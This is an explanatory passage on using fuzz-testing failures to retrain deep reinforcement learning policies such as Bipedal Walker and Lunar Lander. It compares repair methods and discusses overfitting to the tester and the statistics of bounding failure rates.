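The fall in crashes is much too large to be due to chance, since repeated runs on the original networks had a standard deviation of about 13. The average return is weaker evidence that the repair caused no new failures, because a handful of crashes would barely change it over 3,000 episodes. Counting crashes in those episodes would not have ruled out new failures either. Even zero crashes would leave an upper bound of 0.1% on the crash rate, which is higher than the 0.084% rate at which the original networks crashed on the fuzzer's own mutants.

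Labelling frames by hand requires someone who knows the right action. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) instead search for examples of safe behaviour. They collect action sequences that succeed near the states where the policy failed, retrain the policy on those sequences, and repeat the tests. In Super Mario Bros and a set of grid navigation tasks, this fixed most of the unsafe behaviour they had detected. Giving the policy more ordinary training did not make it safer, so extra training time alone does not explain the improvement.

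A developer can also use failures as starting states and let the policy find better actions by trial and error. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, do this during the original training:

1. Before training, generate a fixed pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each with an easier and a harder version of the same situation.
2. After every 2% of training, run the policy several times from both states in each pair. If the easier state earns less every time, add it to a list of bug states.
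3. Start each training episode from a listed bug state with probability p, and from the ordinary distribution otherwise.

Each retraining episode starts from a bug state with probability p = α(1 − Δ), where Δ is the average change in return from one episode to the next, as a share of the highest return. With α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.15, about 43% of episodes start from a bug state. When returns vary more from episode to episode, p falls, so the policy gets more practice on ordinary starts.

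In each of six environments, they trained five policies with this method and five with standard training, then compared the number of bug states at similar levels of return.

| Environment | Pairs in the pool | Bug states compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 1,000 | Fewer at every level of return |
| Highway | 1,000 | Substantially fewer across the levels |
| Dynamic Obstacle | 500 | Slightly fewer at every level |
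| Go To Object | 500 | Fewer at the two highest levels, mixed below |
| Intersection | 500 | Fewer at some levels, more at one |
| Bipedal Walker | 1,000 | Fewer for returns of 230 to 250, otherwise similar |

The method produced high-return policies slightly less often than standard training did. Eniser and colleagues suspect that the Bipedal Walker policy lost the ability to handle ordinary starts during training on bug states.

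The starting states for retraining and for the final bug counts came from the same pool, so a policy could score well by learning those particular states. Eniser and colleagues warn of overfitting when an environment has few bugs, and they lowered α to 0.35 in Go To Object for that reason. Testing on a second pool not used in training would show whether the improvement carries over to other states.

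Restarting from an area instead of a single state makes memorising harder. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) draws a small region around the state just before each violation, merges similar regions, and begins some later episodes inside them.

### A sturdier policy or one fitted to the tester

When a fuzzer finds fewer failures after retraining, the policy may be failing less often. The failures may also have moved to starting states that the fuzzer rarely tests. Or retraining may have changed the returns that guide the search, so that the fuzzer misses failures that remain.

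Kang and colleagues tested for this by retraining their Bipedal Walker policy separately on the crashes from each of six methods, then testing each retrained policy with all six. The training data contained 10,000 steps from crash episodes and 90,000 ordinary steps. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, so crashes supplied just over half of the examples. Unlike the ACAS Xu data, these steps were not labelled with the correct action.

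The table shows the change in the number of failures found in 12 hours. The last column shows how many of the same 1,000 random starts led to failure after retraining, compared with 16 before.

| Source of the crashes | Retested with the same method | Retested with random testing | Retested with MDPFuzz | Failures from 1,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −24% | 26 |
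| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% | 17 |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | 16 |
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% | +31% | 19 |

The policy retrained on failures from quality-diversity search showed the largest improvement when retested with the same search, but random testing and MDPFuzz both found more failures in it than before retraining. Retesting only with that search would have made the policy look much sturdier. Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz reduced the failures found by each of the six methods, although the reductions ranged from 2% to 79.5%.

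Overfitting does not fully explain these results. Quality-diversity search also found 58% fewer failures after retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, even though random testing found 48% more. The number of failures quality-diversity search finds seems to be a poor measure of how often the policy fails. Before retraining, it found only 2,418 failures, compared with an average of 7,330 in the main experiment on the same task. That difference is larger than any that retraining produced.

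CureFuzz has the opposite problem. It found 804 failures before retraining and between 785 and 804 afterwards, regardless of which crashes the policy was retrained on. If the size of its initial corpus limits its count, as the main experiment suggested, the count would barely fall even if the policy had really improved.

The random starts are a fairer test, but 1,000 are too few to detect most of these changes. Even the rise from 16 failures to 26 could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues also report regressions, which normally means starts that passed before retraining and failed afterwards. If they use the term that way, each retrained policy still failed on only two to six of the original 16 starts but failed on nine to 20 that had previously passed.

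Retraining may have fixed most of the old failures and caused new ones, but some of these changes may be due to chance, because the Bipedal Walker environment is partly random.

Testing with another fuzzer can reveal failures that the first one misses, but two fuzzers that both follow falling returns may miss the same failures. New random starts can show whether the failure rate fell. A tester needs about 2,900 starts for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.6% to 0.8%.

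Those starts have to be new for each round of retraining. Suppose a developer produces 20 retrained policies, all with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and keeps any that passes 3,000 random starts. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer could then claim a bound of 0.1% for a policy that is no better than the other 19. To support that claim, the developer would need to run the policy from another 3,000 starts.
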